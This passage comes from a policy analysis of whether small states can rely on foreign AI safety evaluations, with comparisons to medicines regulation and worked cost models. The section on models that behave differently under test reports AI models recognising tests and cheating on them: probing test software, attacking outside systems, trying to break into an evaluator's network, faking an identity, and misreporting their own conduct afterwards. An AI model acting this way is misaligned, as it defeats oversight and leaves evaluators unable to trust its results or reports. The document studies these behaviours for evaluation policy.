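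Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers in the second exercise often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. But a reader can at least ask who reviewed the answers and how often the reviewers agreed. A ministry that gets only a pass rate cannot tell whether it reflects the model's behavior or the judge's scoring.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the automated scoring was worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the test. No Indian institute supported the Telugu and Hindi testing, and Kenya wrote tasks but has no documented role in running the models. The people best placed to notice scoring errors therefore had little say over the scoring tools, though the pattern does not prove that this division of work caused the errors. New Zealand would have even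 less evidence to rely on, because neither safety exercise included te reo Māori.

### Models that behave differently under test

Even a well-designed test in the right language can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

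A model can also behave worse when it recognises that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, one model created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while remarking that such simulations called for responsible and ethical use. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. The English results contained at least seven cases of apparent test awareness across the two models. An evaluator who sees bad behaviour may therefore be overestimating the danger, but false confidence comes from the opposite error, when good behaviour in a test leads the evaluator to underestimate it.

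The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a related problem, which is that models try to cheat on its tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI used a language model to check records of its capture-the-flag tests and found that every model had tried to cheat in some of its runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

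| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage.

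A model that cheats successfully appears more capable than it is, so undetected cheating would usually make the results of a dangerous-capability test too alarming. A relying state therefore has little reason to fear that cheating has made a clean cyber result wrong. But cheating does affect what officials can infer about a model's conduct. When the AI Security Institute asked the models about their attempts, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it, so a ministry cannot rely on asking an agent whether it broke the rules.

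The rates also matter to anyone who gives work to AI agents. At a rate of 7.8%, an agent that carried out 20 tasks would have about an 80% chance of trying to cheat at least once, if the tasks were independent and each was as likely to prompt cheating as AISI's. Ordinary office work may prompt much less cheating than a difficult hacking puzzle. But a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still take improper shortcuts when doing a hospital's accounts.

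Britain's AISI reads the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported. A foreign ministry doesn't have the transcripts, so it has to trust this claim. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman at the American centre, also examines cheating. AISI has warned that pressure to keep up with fast releases could make it difficult to check transcripts properly.

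### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

Medicines offer an older example of a small state that could not test what it imported. In 2022, children in The Gambia began to die of kidney failure after taking medicinal syrups made in India. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the health ministry and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated. By 29 September, the ministry had identified 78 suspected cases, and 66 of the children had died. Three-quarters of the patients were under two. Later official inquiries put the deaths at 70 or more.

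The medicines entered the country on 21 June. On 26 July, a kidney specialist at the only teaching hospital told the ministry about an unusual number of cases. Six weeks later, on 7 September, the ministry advised people to stop using paracetamol syrup. It worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) to have 23 samples tested. Four products from one manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, contained the toxic solvents diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October.

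The Gambia had no medicines quality laboratory of its own. The Voice Gambia's *Parliament releases report on AKI that killed 70 children* reports that a parliamentary inquiry found this delayed the results linking the syrups to the illness. The inquiry also found that the medicines regulator lacked staff and resources. According to Jaiteh, who covered the inquiry for the same newspaper, the importer had followed all the regulations for importing medicines, including the contaminated batch. Compliance with those regulations therefore did not show that the syrup was safe to drink.

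A foreign regulator did later issue a misleading finding. In December, days before the Gambian inquiry published its report, India's drugs regulator ruled out contamination in the four products, as Fortune India noted. The children had already died, so this finding cannot explain why the syrups reached them. But it put the Gambian authorities in the position of a state that relies on foreign sources and finds that they disagree. They could weigh the WHO-supported tests against India's assurance. Without those tests, they would have had only the pattern of illness as evidence against it.

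*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* attributes at least 60% of the cases to the adulterated medicines and suggests that closer surveillance also detected cases with other causes. It recommends that the government test samples of imported medicines.

The missing laboratory was not the only failure. A laboratory helps only if an institution uses it and acts on what it finds. A presidential task force called for a national laboratory in 2023, but *Gov't urged to establish medical quality control lab* (Jaw, 2023) reported that much of the blame fell on the regulator's negligence. Three years later, national auditors could not check whether the regulator had carried out the investigation's recommendations, because the regulator had not given them the report. *MCA claims it was not served AKI report amid audit concerns* (Ceesay, 2026) reported the regulator's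 claim that nobody had served it with a copy.

The comparison with AI has limits. A chemist can determine whether a bottle contains diethylene glycol, and the answer is the same in Banjul and Delhi, but no laboratory can yet determine as conclusively whether a frontier model is safe. A national AI institute would therefore remove less uncertainty than a medicines laboratory. The Gambian deaths are also stronger evidence of the danger of importing without testing than of the danger of trusting a foreign test. But they do show how a product can meet every formal requirement when nobody in the country can examine it.

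### What officials would trust instead

Defenders of relying on foreign evaluations can reply that the institutes have been open about their limits, so a ministry that ignores their warnings is making its own mistake. AISI has refused to certify models, and its post on Mythos set out the limits of the test.

Clear warnings do not always prevent that mistake, even among experts. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, drew more reassurance from Mythos's failure in the industrial simulation than the test supported. The mistake apparently did little harm, because the agency still told organisations to strengthen their defences. Misreadings can also exaggerate a danger, as the Center for European Policy Analysis's article on Mythos did. Neither example shows how often officials misread clean test results, or that a government adopted a dangerous model because it misread one.

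A stronger reply is that, without the foreign result, the ministry might accept the seller's assurances and adopt the model without precautions. The calculation at the start of this section assumed that it would take precautions and lose 10. If it took none, it would expect to lose 20, and the overrated test, with its loss of 13.6, would be a clear improvement.

The right comparison depends on how the ministry behaves under pressure from hospitals that want the product and a company that wants to sell it. If q is the probability that the ministry would trust the seller, its expected loss without a test is 10 + 10q, and the overrated test does better whenever q is above 0.36. A reliably cautious ministry should therefore keep its precautions until it knows how well the foreign test works in its own hospitals. A ministry that would otherwise believe the seller's claims is better off with the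 test, even at half the sensitivity it assumes.

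## Whether reliance discourages domestic capacity

Following a foreign test can be the right choice for a ministry today and still leave the country weaker later, if officials stop building their own ability to test because someone else's results are free. Opponents of reliance fear this crowding out. The calculations so far held the ministry's abilities fixed, so they left this effect out.

### How a free result lowers the value of a local test

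A local test is a small evaluation in a state's own languages, systems and uses, run by or for that state. Suppose the health ministry from the earlier examples could pay for one that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. As before, a fifth of models are dangerous, adopting a dangerous one causes 100 units of harm, and taking precautions causes a loss of 10 units.

With no foreign result, the local test flags 180 of the 200 dangerous models in every 1,000, and 80 of the 800 safe ones. The ministry takes precautions with those 260 and loses 2,600 units. It adopts the rest, including 20 dangerous models that cause 2,000 units of harm. The average loss is 4.6 units per model, compared with 10 if the ministry had no test, so the local test reduces the loss by 5.4 units per model.

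Now suppose the ministry can already read the results of a foreign test that it believes catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that the foreign and local tests err independently. Using the foreign results alone, it expects to lose 6.4 units per model. After a foreign warning, the local test changes nothing, because even a clean local result leaves an 18% chance of danger and the ministry still takes precautions. The local test matters only for the 760 models in 1,000 that pass the foreign test, of which 40 are dangerous. It flags 36 of those 40, which prevents 3,600 units of harm, but it also flags 72 safe models. Taking precautions with all 108 loses 1,080 units, so adding the local test reduces the expected loss by 2,520 units, or 2.52 per model.

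If the local test costs 3 per model, only a ministry with no foreign result buys it. A ministry that already has a foreign result would spend 3 to save 2.52.

In this example, the free foreign result crowds out the local test only because the testing team is a fixed cost. A ministry has to employ testers before it knows which models will pass abroad, so the price of 3 is each model's share of the cost of a standing team. If the ministry could hire testers for one model at a time, it would test only the 76% that passed the foreign test and pay an average of 2.28 per model for the same gain of 2.52.

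### When going without is a sensible economy

If the ministry is right about the foreign test, it has lost nothing by having no testers of its own. It expects to lose 6.4 per model. Without a foreign institute, it would have built a team and lost 7.6, including the team's cost. The foreign result has replaced a local laboratory and left the public better off.

The calculation changes quickly if the foreign test is worse than officials believe. The table assumes that they keep trusting it and that, when they have both results, they adopt a model only if both are clean.

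| True sensitivity of the foreign test | Loss with the foreign test alone | Loss with both tests | Saving from the local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

With a local test in place, the loss hardly rises as the foreign test gets worse, because the local test catches most of what the foreign one misses. The local test is therefore also insurance against being wrong about the foreign one, a benefit the ministry ignores when it assumes the foreign test's sensitivity is 80%. At a price of 3, forgoing the local test is the right decision only if that sensitivity is actually above about 77%, and nobody knows the sensitivity of a frontier test that precisely. A ministry that does no testing also gives up one of the few ways to find out, which is to look closely at the models on which the two tests disagree.

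The foreign result may also fail to arrive, in which case the local test is the only one and saves 5.4 instead of 2.52. If the foreign result is missing for a share *u* of models, the local test saves 2.52 + 2.88*u* on average, which exceeds 3 once *u* is above one in six. After the dispute over AISI's access in autumn 2026, a careful official could hardly rule out a share that large.

The table is based on the assumption that the local test and AISI's miss dangers independently, which favours the local test. A small team in Wellington that copied AISI's methods would tend to miss the same dangers, so its test would save less than the table suggests. Independence is more plausible if the local test covers something AISI did not test, such as how the model behaves in te reo Māori when connected to a hospital's own records.

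### Budgets, staff and skill

A finance ministry asked to pay for testers would reason much as the health ministry did. It would compare the proposed team with what officials can already read for free, and see a saving of 2.52, compared with 5.4 in a country without foreign results. It is hard to establish whether this has happened anywhere. New Zealand spends its main AI research money on innovation, but its government's preference for light regulation would explain that choice just as well as the availability of free British results.

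Staff are scarcer than money because few people can test frontier models. A country with no testing team has no job to offer them, so they leave or do something else. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government at salaries below those in the private sector. Work on unreleased models is probably part of the attraction, and a relying state cannot offer that either.

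Lost skill takes time to rebuild. AISI took about four months to hire its first 23 researchers, even with a large budget and companies that wanted to cooperate. In autumn 2026, only 17 days passed between the report that the White House wanted new models kept from AISI and the report that it had changed its mind. A relying state that started recruiting after the first report would still have been recruiting when the second appeared.

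South Africa's former medicines regulator, the Medicines Control Council, came to depend on outside evaluators without planning to, because its workload kept growing while its resources did not. The evaluators were already overworked, and according to *The South African Regulatory System*, the council had no effective contracts for managing their performance and no sustainable way of getting their reports on time. Because the evaluators were hired experts rather than foreign agencies, the case is evidence more about losing in-house skill than about using foreign findings. The article proposes that the regulator build and keep its own scientific staff.

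### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied crowding out in settings where many people receive the same free information and can pay for more. *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014), a standard treatment, models people who want to choose an action that suits an unknown fact about the world, and who may also want to act as others do. Each person decides how precise a private signal to buy, knowing how precise the free public signal will be. Then they see both signals and act.

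People buy less private information when the public signal is more precise. According to Szkup's (2012) slides on an early version of the paper, if every extra unit of precision costs the same, each unit of public precision displaces 1 ÷ (1 − α) units of private precision, where α measures how much people want to match each other. Each public unit therefore displaces one private unit when people have no wish to match (α = 0), and two when α is 0.5.

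Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, reaches a similar result using a different model of the cost of information. People who do not care about matching each other add just enough private information to the free public signal to reach a fixed level of knowledge, so a better signal leaves them knowing as much as before and spending less to learn it. People who want to match end up knowing less in total when the public signal improves. Because the signal also helps them predict each other, they cut back their private information by more than the signal adds.

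Governments do sometimes want to match each other's decisions. Companies dislike rules that differ between countries, and a minister can more easily defend a mistake that every ally also made. If those motives are strong, British results could reduce what governments collectively know about AI models, even if each government reads the results correctly. Ui also finds that when the wish to match is very strong, the same public signal can lead to different outcomes, including one where everyone acquires information and one where nobody does. A small state's decision to build a team may then depend on whether its neighbours are building theirs.

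These results don't show that free information is bad on balance. In Ui's model, publishing nothing is never the best policy, and improving a very imprecise public signal always raises welfare, partly because people save what they would have spent on gathering information themselves. But people in both models know exactly how precise the public signal is. Relying states don't know how precise foreign evaluations are, and this caused most of the danger in the worked example.

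Free information can also have the opposite effect. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues asked 156 students in Guatemala and the United States to guess whether a jar held mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each student saw four balls drawn for free and could pay to see up to five more. The researchers varied how many of the free balls students saw before deciding whether to buy more.

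When more free balls were on the way, students who had seen equal numbers of red and blue bought fewer balls, while students who already leaned towards one colour bought more. Someone who has seen three reds and a blue, with no free balls left, would need at least three more blues to change their guess, so buying one or two is pointless. Someone who has seen two reds and expects two more free balls is equally confident, but a single bought ball might tip their decision.

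The same can happen with tests of AI models. Two of the lenient tests described earlier helped the ministry only when it used both. A ministry in that position has more reason to pay for its own test once a foreign one exists. A foreign test discourages domestic testing most when its result is enough to settle the decision.

*The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* finds a similar effect in financial markets, where free public information can lead an informed trader to buy more private information. This finding has limited relevance here because the trader, unlike a health ministry, profits from knowing more than the rest of the market.

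### The knowledge needed to use a foreign result

The worked example treats a foreign test and a local one as substitutes, but research on how companies learn suggests that the two are partly complements. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to judge and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. They cited earlier findings that firms that do their own research make better use of outside information. On this view, a firm that closes its laboratory and relies on its competitors' published research will gradually lose the ability to understand that research.

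The ministry's figures illustrate how much this ability might help. Suppose the foreign test catches 80% of dangerous models in half of the ministry's decisions and 40% in the other half, perhaps because half of the ministry's systems work in a language that the foreign testers never tried. If officials cannot tell the two kinds of decision apart, they can rely only on the average of 60%. At that rate the test does not help them, because they expect to lose 10 whether they follow it or not.

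Officials who know enough about testing to see where someone else's test applies follow it where it is good and take precautions where it is poor. Their average loss is (6.4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 8.2. This knowledge reduces their loss by 1.8 per decision, even though they run no tests themselves.

The ability to interpret foreign test results is useful only if there are such results, so in this respect reliance gives a government more reason to employ experts. But people usually learn to judge tests by running some. A government that cuts its testers because foreign results are free may also lose the people best able to interpret those results, and budgets would not show this loss.

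### African evaluators and the joint tests

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Adan and colleagues' November 2026 study of who controls evaluations. They searched for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently coded each project from public documents and settled their disagreements by discussion.

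Control over an AI test can be divided into design authority, which is deciding what the test measures and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is controlling the computing, data, money and model access it needs. African teams often had design authority without infrastructure authority. For example, Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, designed Uhura, a question-answering benchmark in six African languages, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' own services, with free credits from OpenAI. The companies could have ended that access at any time.

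Only two of the twelve projects reached a high degree of independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a study of sentiment in tweets by South African universities. Both controlled their own design and infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

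Neither project was expensive. Sunbird used about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation, and the South African team had no outside funding. A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona ran on one ordinary graphics card, with hospitals in five African countries supplying the scans but doing none of the analysis. Hardware was not the main obstacle to work of this kind. All twelve relied on temporary grants, credits or time slots, and none had access to a model before its release.

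The researchers also coded what each member of the international testing network did in its three joint exercises, producing 29 records that each cover one institute in one exercise. In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it had written ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the leaders, only one other institute contributed new tasks. But the reports do not record Kenya running a model in either exercise. The leading institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

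The reports do not record Canada running a model either. It translated, labelled and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped with the cyber analysis. Canada is a rich country, so poverty alone cannot explain the division of work.

The same records contain some evidence that joint work builds ability. Four institutes ran models in the February exercise and six did in July. According to the records, France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office ran their own tests only in July, and Japan only in February. The numbers are small and the two exercises tested different things, but the records do not suggest that network members were coming to rely on others' results.

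Adan and colleagues caution that a role missing from the reports may still have existed. The records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada were unable to run models or had agreed to specialise in something else, or whether Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself. They also cannot show whether the network crowded out domestic capacity, because that would require knowing what Kenya would have built if there had been no network to join. Kenya has a permanent team with a mandate lasting several years, which is more than most countries have, but the researchers found no dedicated computing.

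### Medicines regulators that use foreign reviews

Medicines regulators have relied on each other for decades. Under the World Health Organization's definition of reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. WHO supports reliance as a general principle in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), so that each regulator can concentrate on work that nobody abroad can do for it, such as watching for side effects and inspecting local factories. Medical device regulators have since adopted the approach in guidance from their international forum, IMDRF (2026).

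WHO sets out six principles for reliance. Any regulator may rely on others, whatever its resources, and it keeps its sovereignty over the decision. It should be open about whom it relies on and why, act within national law, and apply reliance consistently to defined kinds of product. The last principle is competence on both sides. The agency that did the review must be good at its job, and the one using it must have senior staff who can apply foreign findings at home. WHO tells countries to use reliance to maintain and build local capacity rather than to cut the regulator's resources, and to fund reliance in a way that does not damage the regulator's finances or competence.

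The best measurements of reliance in practice come from South Africa. In 2018 a new regulator, SAHPRA, inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications from the Medicines Control Council. Its project to clear them included shorter reviews where a company could supply the full assessment report from a trusted foreign agency. Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* that the median time to approval for new medicines was 446 days with reliance and 619 without.

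Only part of that difference is time the regulator saved. Reliance cut the median time for reviewing manufacturing and quality data from 284 days to 125, but 71 of the 159 days saved were time that companies spent answering questions. Assessors also said that large multinational companies were more likely to supply complete foreign reports, so the medicines on the faster route may have had better paperwork to begin with.

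Reliance did not replace investment either. The project had extra money and expertise, and the agency improved its staffing and information systems over the same period. In 2017 the old regulator, which reviewed everything in full, took a median of 1,141 days to approve a medicine, while the new one's full reviews took 619. The comparison is rough because the mix of medicines differed, but it suggests that better resources may have saved more time than reliance did.

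South African reviewers kept making their own judgements. They added warnings about who should not take the medicine in 37 of 50 cases, and their advice on fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding differed from the foreign agency's in 42. Danks and colleagues treat this as a failure to embrace reliance, but it is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about lost skill.

The assessors also reported that reading foreign reports taught new staff how to evaluate a medicine, write up the findings and ask companies questions. This is the best evidence in the medicines literature that reliance can build skill, but it is weak. It comes from assessors who were willing to join the project, some of the researchers worked for the regulator, and nobody tested what the assessors knew before and after.

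Evaluations of reliance often measure speed but not domestic capacity. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes an oncology pilot that cut approval times by an average of three months, 38% below what the participants expected. *A Mixed Methods Study to Explore Relevant Metrics for a Results Framework* found, from a small set of interviews, that regulators focused closely on timelines and days to market. An agency could improve on these measures every year while its scientists became less able to review a medicine by themselves.

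Comparing countries does not settle whether reliance discourages domestic capacity, because agencies that are already weak tend to rely on others. According to *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*, 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean rely on decisions made elsewhere, and most adopted the practice because they lacked the resources for a full review. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* reports that even the African regulators at the third of WHO's four maturity levels have too few staff for their duties.

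A ministry that relies on AISI would probably learn less than the South African assessors did. They worked from unredacted reports that set out the evidence and the questions put to the company, whereas AISI's published posts give a summary. Unredacted reports were hard to get even in medicine. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters authorising it to ask foreign agencies directly, but it received fewer than five reports that way. Companies also had a reason to hand over their paperwork because SAHPRA could refuse to approve a medicine, while most small states have no comparable power over an AI developer. *Trust Beyond Borders* adds that poorer countries' reliance on European agencies is often one-way, and that joint assessments can build expertise if the arrangement is supportive and lasts.

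### The scare over the CVE catalogue

Cyber security also has a free foreign source that once looked likely to fail, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with money from the US government. Defenders all over the world have used it since 1999.

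On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would run out the next day. The US cyber security agency extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Meanwhile, some board members announced a foundation so that the catalogue would no longer depend on a single government, and Luxembourg's computer emergency centre proposed a decentralised numbering system. On 13 May, the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, launched a European vulnerability database.

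Europe went without an official catalogue of its own for a quarter of a century while the American one was free, then produced one within a month of the scare. ENISA was already building it because an EU directive had required it since 2022, so the timing doesn't show that the scare reversed a crowding-out effect. The scare mostly gave people a reason to pay attention. The new database also draws on CVE's records, so Europe still depends on CVE, though less than before. Going without a European catalogue was not necessarily a mistake, since one shared set of numbers is more useful than several competing ones.

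Europe could respond quickly because it already employed people who understood vulnerability data. A state without them would have had to wait for the contract extension. AI testing would be harder to replace at short notice. A vulnerability catalogue can be assembled largely from public reports, but a new testing team would still need developers' permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Sharing tools as well as results

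Some of what foreign institutes share makes domestic capacity cheaper to build. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including in the United States. They also report that governments in France, Japan and elsewhere have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Those governments could have waited for British results instead, so their choice is evidence that access to foreign results does not strongly discourage domestic testing. However, most of them are much richer than the typical state that relies on foreign evaluations.

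A published foreign result weakens the ministry's case for buying a local test, while free software such as Inspect strengthens it. In the example, the foreign result lowers the local test's value from 5.4 to 2.52, which is below its cost of 3. If Inspect and its accompanying guidance cut that cost to 2, the ministry would buy the test even if it already had the foreign result.

An institute that uses Inspect also avoids the position Kenya was in during the joint exercises. Once it has downloaded the software, it can run its own tasks when it likes, change the scoring and publish what it finds, and its copy will keep working even if Britain stops supporting it. The institute still has to find staff, computing and access to the models.

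When many testers use the same tool, a flaw in it could distort all their results in the same direction. In the network's first joint exercise, the teams found Singapore's scoring error only because their figures disagreed. The local test in the worked example is valuable mainly because its errors are independent of the foreign test's. A state that borrows Inspect therefore gains most if it writes its own tasks and has its own people read the answers.

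## Arrangements between full reliance and a national institute

A government that cannot afford an institute on the British scale can still commission local tests, hire outside evaluators, share a testing body with other states or employ a few people to read foreign results. Some governments already fall between full reliance and a national institute. Adan and colleagues report that Australia ran its own tests in the international network's exercises of February and July 2025, months before its government announced an institute.

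### A few people who read foreign results

The cheapest arrangement is a team of three or four officials who run few tests or none. When AISI or METR publishes a finding about a model, the officials work out which government systems use it, whether the test conditions resemble local ones, and what a ministry should do differently. They also write to evaluators and vendors when a result leaves out information the team needs.

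Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the country's industry department, has published what is in effect a checklist for reading foreign evaluations. *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also calls for a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A ministry with no one who knows this could easily buy the wrong chatbot because of a four-point difference.

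The Canadian post also distinguishes between audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted governments may get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may get full details of the weaknesses. A small state is more likely to be trusted with sensitive material if it employs someone who can store it securely and knows how to use it. But the post gives the members of the international network as its example of trusted government institutions, and New Zealand is not a member.

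Suppose a team of four officials costs NZ$800,000 a year, or NZ$200,000 each with overheads. In the earlier example, knowing where a foreign test applied saved the ministry 1.8 units per decision. If a unit is worth NZ$100,000, each decision saves NZ$180,000, so the team covers its cost at five decisions a year. These prices are invented, and reaching five decisions is the harder part, because few of a smaller state's choices about AI depend on frontier tests.

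A team that reviews foreign evaluations lets a government decide how much weight to give each result and when to keep its precautions even though a test found no danger. The team can't find dangers that nobody abroad looked for. Its members should occasionally repeat a published test on an open model to keep up their judgement.

### Local tests and what they cost

The computing for a local test can be very cheap. Even at an assumed price of US$10 an hour, the 20 or so GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) in Sunbird AI's Ugandan speech-recognition study would cost about US$200. SAfriSenti, the South African study of tweets, had no external funding. It used hardware belonging to the researchers' institutions, rented some computing and relied on volunteers to label the data.

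Neither project tested safety. Sunbird, for example, studied how speech recognition changes with the amount of training data. A serious test of an AI agent needs long runs, a sealed environment and people who know how attackers work. People are the larger expense even when the test measures how well a model understands a small language. Adan and colleagues note that dependence on volunteers limited how far SAfriSenti could grow.

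Projects like these also tend to stop. AfroBench, a set of tests covering 64 African languages, ran on computing credits from two providers. IrokoBench, another African-language benchmark, needed five short-term sources, each of which its researchers had to apply for separately. None of the five benchmarking projects in the study had documented computing secured for the next round of models. A ministry that wants to test a chatbot again after every update therefore needs a small permanent budget more than a large grant.

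Beginners can get some free help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to choose an existing test, control its cost and check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever is easy to score automatically. The guide leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice.

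The guide leaves out much of what a relying state would find difficult. It doesn't cover red teaming, AI agents, building new tests or interpreting results. A team in Wellington could follow it to run a published English benchmark, but would need other help to write tasks in te reo Māori and to decide what score was good enough.

A local test lets a state decide whether a particular system suits particular users. It is a poor way to look for biological or cyber dangers that take rare expertise to detect, and it can't cover unreleased models.

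### Hired evaluators

A government that needs two or three tests a year may do better to hire a firm or a university department. At an assumed US$1,500 per person per day, two people working for four weeks would cost US$60,000. Singapore has run a pilot that matched organisations using AI with specialist testers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends the pilot as a reference for outside evaluators with limited resources.

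The other contract terms matter as much as the price. Adan and colleagues measure the African projects against AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It requires that evaluators have sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their findings. A ministry could copy those conditions into its contract. It should also obtain the test questions and the raw answers, so that someone else can repeat the work if the firm closes or raises its price.

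Hired evaluators have their own interests. A firm may hope that the developer will be its next client, and a university group may run its tests on credits that the developer can withdraw. Either could give the ministry a gentler report without falsifying anything. The Canadian checklist calls for evaluators to disclose such relationships, but this helps little when a ministry has only one bidder.

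Hiring testers suits a clear, occasional question, such as whether a benefits chatbot leaks personal data. It works badly when nobody in government can write the specification or recognise a weak report. South Africa's old medicines regulator had this kind of problem with its outside evaluators. A state that hires its testers therefore still needs at least one or two of the officials described above.

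### What Australia is paying for

Australia has gone further and founded a small institute. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law, puts the funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reported that A$3.5 million was for the first year, which leaves almost A$9 million for each of the next three.

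The table uses Dudley-Nicholson's figures for Britain and Canada, and an estimate for Singapore from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

| Institute | Funding | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $120 million a year | $120 million |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | $11 million |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million |
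| Australia | $29.8 million over four years | $7.5 million |

Officials told ministers that the institute would help agencies and regulators keep their safety measures up to date, reduce avoidable harm from advanced AI and improve decisions about where to use it. They said it would also reaffirm the commitments to international cooperation that Australia had made at summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and help Australia shape international rules in its own interests.

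The institute is a branch of the department with four teams, only one of which runs technical tests. The others watch for emerging risks, advise agencies and regulators, and track whether those bodies act. The institute has no statutory powers and does not enforce anything. Officials planned to start in-house testing of frontier models by 30 April 2026, about five months after the announcement.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why Australia was spending so much less on its AI Safety Institute than Britain and Canada were on theirs. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would get stronger over time. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argued for as much as A$100 million a year.

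At an assumed A$200,000 per person, A$7.9 million would pay for about 40 staff if the institute bought no computing. AISI started with fewer, so a staff of that size could be workable. Getting access to unreleased models is harder, and the Australian government may still have to wait for British results on them unless it can make its own arrangements with developers.

### Sharing a testing body

Pooling can make a test worthwhile for countries that would not fund it alone. In the earlier example, a local test cost 3 units per model but saved only 2.52 for a ministry that already had a foreign result. Suppose two countries use the same language, and one of the 3 units covers testing on each country's own records and systems. They can split the other two units, so each pays 1 + 1 = 2 units, which is less than the 2.52 it saves.

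Each government would gain even more by letting the other pay, since it could wait for the shared part to be published and read it for free. If both wait, there is no test, so a pooled body needs a way to make members contribute. It also has to choose whose languages and risks to prioritise, and it may rarely put those of its smallest members first.

The European Union has dealt with the first problem through law. The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for companies to bring older models into line. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the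 Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Malta therefore has a claim on a testing body with legal powers that AISI lacks. Its national authority can ask the Commission to use those powers when the authority's own work requires it. If the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the model inside, the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever the office considers relevant. National authorities can also call on the Act's panel of scientific experts, though they may have to pay. Before the office evaluates a model, it has to consult a board on which every member state has a seat.

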